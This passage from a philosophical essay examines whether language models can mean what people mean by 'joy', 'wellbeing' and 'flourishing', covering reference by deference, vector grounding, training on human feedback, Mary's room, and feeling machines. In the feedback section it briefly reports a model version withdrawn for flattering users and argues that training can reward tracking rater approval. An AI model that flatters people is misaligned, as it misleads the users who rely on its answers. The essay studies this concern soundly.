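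Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with others is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learns to write fluently on it, they expect most people to agree that he can refer to Peano. They imagine him sending messages such as "Get me out of here!", and he presumably has feelings, so he is a poor case for "joy" even though he is a good one for "Peano".

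### Is it enough to defer to people who feel joy?

Someone who wants to know whether a tree is a beech can ask a botanist, but there is no equivalent expert on joy. Although psychologists know more than most of us about what causes joy, each person has felt only their own. This may not matter for reference, since Luke's word referred to Peano without any expert checking it. If people who feel joy use "joy" to refer to it, someone in their community who has never felt it probably can too.

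Not everyone can defer to other people about what "joy" means, though, because then the word would refer to nothing. Some speakers must be connected to joy in another way, most obviously by having felt it. So a community may need some members who have felt joy, but it doesn't follow that every member must have.

"Wellbeing" and "flourishing" are harder cases. Unlike "water", whose history leads back to a liquid, "flourishing" has been applied to tomato plants, cities and many kinds of human life, and people who study flourishing disagree about what it is. A machine that deferred to VanderWeele would use the word to mean his five domains, while one that deferred to a hedonist would use it to mean pleasure. If people don't use the word to refer to a single thing, its meaning will be just as unsettled for a machine that learns it from them.

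For evaluative words, history may matter less than how people use the word to make choices. In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined another Twin Earth, where people use "good" to decide what to do, as we do, but have learned to apply it to somewhat different things. Horgan and Timmons thought we would say that these people disagree with us about what is good, rather than that their word has a different meaning, as we say of "water" on Twin Earth. If they are right, a machine that uses "flourishing" to decide which lives to promote could mean what we mean by the word and still have a dreadful view of what flourishing is.

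*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that an inherited history explains how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses but leaves something underdescribed. For "joy", the missing part is fairly clearly the ability to recognize it. Luke can refer to Peano and fail to recognize him in a photograph, and a machine could likewise refer to joy without being able to tell which of two people was joyful. Such a machine would have false beliefs about joy rather than true beliefs about smiles, but it might do just as much harm.

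### What training on human feedback adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as its words. They ask whether the vectors it computes with are about anything outside the text, and call this the *vector grounding problem*. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a representation's connection to the senses, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, to a store of facts, and to the thing it refers to. They argue that only the last solves the problem, because the others connect one representation to another.

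One thought experiment is meant to show that sensory data would not be enough for a model to mean what we mean. An implant records everything millions of people perceive and do over their lives, and a model is trained to continue these recordings. The model would connect "dog" with barking and fur, but it would still only be predicting recordings. Presumably the same would be true if the recordings included racing hearts.

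On this account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has survived evolution or learning because it does. A model can get the information indirectly, just as most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet still have thoughts about it. The history of selection explains how a state can be mistaken. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is there.

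Predicting the next word seems to select only for information about words. But people who judge a model's answers reward truthfulness, among other things, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training on this feedback can give a model's states the function of representing the world, even if the model has only ever processed text.

The argument is stronger for uranium than for joy, because a rater can look up a fact about uranium. Suppose instead that she reads two replies to a widower's letter and picks the one she thinks would comfort him. Her choice rewards states that carry information about what comforts people, but also states that carry information about what raters think is comforting or what they enjoy reading. Because she never learns whether the widower felt better, nothing in the training separates these possibilities.

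Philosophers discuss a similar difficulty with frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that flies past. It is hard to say whether evolution selected the frog's visual system for detecting flies or small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière can rightly reply that a state may represent something and still be wrong much of the time, as when a nervous deer takes every rustle for a predator. But we first need to know what the state is supposed to detect. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its model that flattered users, which suggests that the state is sometimes supposed to detect approval.

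In a later blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough by itself. For example, a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move. This may be more promising for joy, since a character's feelings are hidden, like the board, and affect what she does next. Claude's emotion vectors become active when a text implies a feeling without naming it, and they influence what the model does. But joy is much less sharply defined than the position of a bishop, and many of the joyful people in the training text are fictional.

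Critics have not accepted the general argument. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved. One commenter on the blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states produce successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can grant the thermometer point, since they say that representing something does not amount to understanding it. Kryszak's point is harder to answer because the controller seems to meet both of their conditions.

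They also warn that a model's representations might be partly or wholly "alien". The state closest to our concept of joy might include some things we would never call joy and leave out others that we would.

### Mary and the feeling of joy

In a 1982 paper, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

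Suppose instead that Mary has seen colours but has never felt joy. She knows everything about the brains of joyful people and can predict who will cry at a wedding. Then one morning she feels joy herself, and says she now knows what they were talking about.

Many philosophers explain Mary's discovery by saying she gains a *phenomenal concept*, one that a person can have only after having the experience. If "joy" expresses such a concept, Mary did not fully share the word's meaning before that morning, and a machine without feelings could not either, however its designers trained it.

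In 2009, Derek Ball and Michael Tye separately argued that there are no concepts of experience that a person can have only after having the experience. They relied on cases like Burge's. If a man can have the concept of arthritis while misunderstanding it, Mary can have everyone else's concept of joy before she has felt any. She can wonder whether joy is anything like the pleasure of a warm bath and, when she finally feels joy, decide that it is not. She seems to have answered her earlier question, which she couldn't have done if her earlier thoughts had been about something else or had used a different concept. The women who breathed carbon dioxide and called their new feeling "panic" may be a real example of this.

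Tye thinks Mary gains acquaintance with the experience, which he regards as knowledge of a thing rather than of a further fact. If he is right, lacking that acquaintance did not stop her from meaning what other people meant.

Torin Alter and others reply that having a concept is different from mastering it. The man with arthritis has the concept but does not fully grasp it, and Mary may be in the same position until she feels joy. Both sides can therefore agree that she talked about joy before she felt it and that she lacked something. They disagree about whether what she lacked is part of the concept. For someone designing a machine, it matters more that Mary could not recognize joy in herself or compare it from memory with another feeling.

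Mary's case is harder to adapt to "wellbeing" or "flourishing", because no single experience would make her say, "So that's flourishing." She might understand flourishing less well if she had never enjoyed anything, but if joy were the only feeling she had missed, she would probably understand it as well as most people.

### Thinkers without senses

Language models may seem worse off than Mary, because they lack eyes and ears as well as joy. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a being could think without ever having senses or even mental images. He calls such a being a pure thinker and suggests that it might start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and then proving that there are infinitely many primes.

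Chalmers thinks the evidence supports only the claim that some concepts consist partly of sensory experience, though an opponent could say that all do. The concept of red is a plausible example, unlike the concept of two. He also thinks the arguments of Putnam and Burge do not rule out a pure thinker, because a being could understand "two" without deferring to anyone.

Joy seems more like red than like the number two, in that understanding it may require experience. Chalmers counts interoception, the perception of the body's internal state, as a sense, so a pure thinker, which has no senses, has never felt warmth in its chest. But it might still have some feelings. Chalmers discusses Avicenna's eleventh-century thought experiment about a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still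 be aware that he existed. The man might also feel pleased to exist. Adding cameras and robotic arms to a language model would give it something like senses, but not necessarily feelings.

A thinker with no inputs could work out facts about the number two by itself, but it would need other people to give it the concept of joy, and it could never hear from them. A language model is better placed to acquire the concept, because it has at least received the word.

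### A pill that leaves people content

These disagreements matter in practice when people have no settled way of using the word. Suppose a company invents a pill that makes people feel calm and pleased all day. People who take it say they are happy, but they lose interest in their gardens, their friends' news and how their children are doing at school. A government asks an AI system whether handing out the pill would increase joy, wellbeing and flourishing.

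If the system shares only our use of "joy" in familiar cases, we cannot predict what it will say about the pill, which separates things that normally go together. The pill produces a pleasant state that people want more of, but nothing very good has happened and nobody sings. A system trained on text will have processed Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps people docile, and might condemn the pill for that reason, while one trained on smiles might recommend it. If meaning is only conceptual role, there may be no fact that makes either answer wrong until people extend the concept themselves, as they extended "payment" to cover credit cards.

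If the system refers to joy through the human community, it can be wrong about whether the pill produces joy, provided that "joy" picks out a definite state. The pill either produces that state or does not, even if nobody yet knows which. The system should then compare the brains of people on the pill with those of joyful people, and ask people what they think. Whom it asks matters a great deal, because people on the pill may call their state joy because they no longer care about the difference. A system that deferred to whatever people said after taking it could settle the question by giving everyone the pill.

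Acquaintance with joy would help someone compare it with what the pill produces. A woman who remembers the day her daughter was born could take the pill for a week and report that it feels like the hour after a good lunch and nothing like that day. A machine that had felt neither could not make this comparison, but it could read her report. It would do better to read reports from many people, some written after they had stopped taking the pill, since the pill might also affect what they remember or how much they care about describing it accurately. So if recognizing joy here requires acquaintance with it, the machine may be able to rely on other people's.

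Their reports would not settle whether the pill increases wellbeing or flourishing. The woman and her husband might both take it and agree about exactly how it feels, but disagree about whether a life spent like that would go well. To judge this, the system would need to understand why people mind losing their interests, which may be difficult if it has never minded anything.

### Machines with bodily needs

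The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed building machines to which things would matter. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that researchers often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They want a machine to have its own goal of preserving itself, as living things do. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and energy within certain limits, a process called homeostasis. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, their machine would sense threats to its existence and then have to develop feelings to guide it away from them.

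A system might regulate itself without feeling anything. A fridge keeps its temperature within limits without enjoying it, and a robot could retreat from danger just because a number had fallen too low. Man and Damasio describe their aim as the "artificial equivalent of feeling", which could mean a real feeling or something that only serves the same function.

Suppose the robot really did dread a flat battery and enjoy being recharged. Like the man who had known contentment but not joy, it could use its own good feelings to make sense of a description of joy, which a machine that felt nothing could not do. It would also know what it is to care about something, which might help it understand "wellbeing" and "flourishing".

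But the robot's feelings would be about charge, heat and wear. A person can be overjoyed by a goal in a football match, or because her sister has come safely out of surgery, though neither meets a bodily need of her own. The robot might conclude that joy is what it feels at the charging point. A machine without feelings would have to ask people about the contentment pill, whereas this robot might rely on its own experience and confidently approve of a drug that made everyone feel as it does when fully charged.

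Teaching could reduce the danger. People's feelings probably differ somewhat too, and children still learn the word from shared occasions. Many people say that a dog is overjoyed when its owner comes home because the occasion and behaviour fit, without worrying whether it feels exactly as they do. If the robot had pleasant feelings on enough of the occasions when people have them, its teachers could correct its use of "joy" as parents correct a child's. If it felt pleased only while charging, they would have few shared occasions from which to teach the word.
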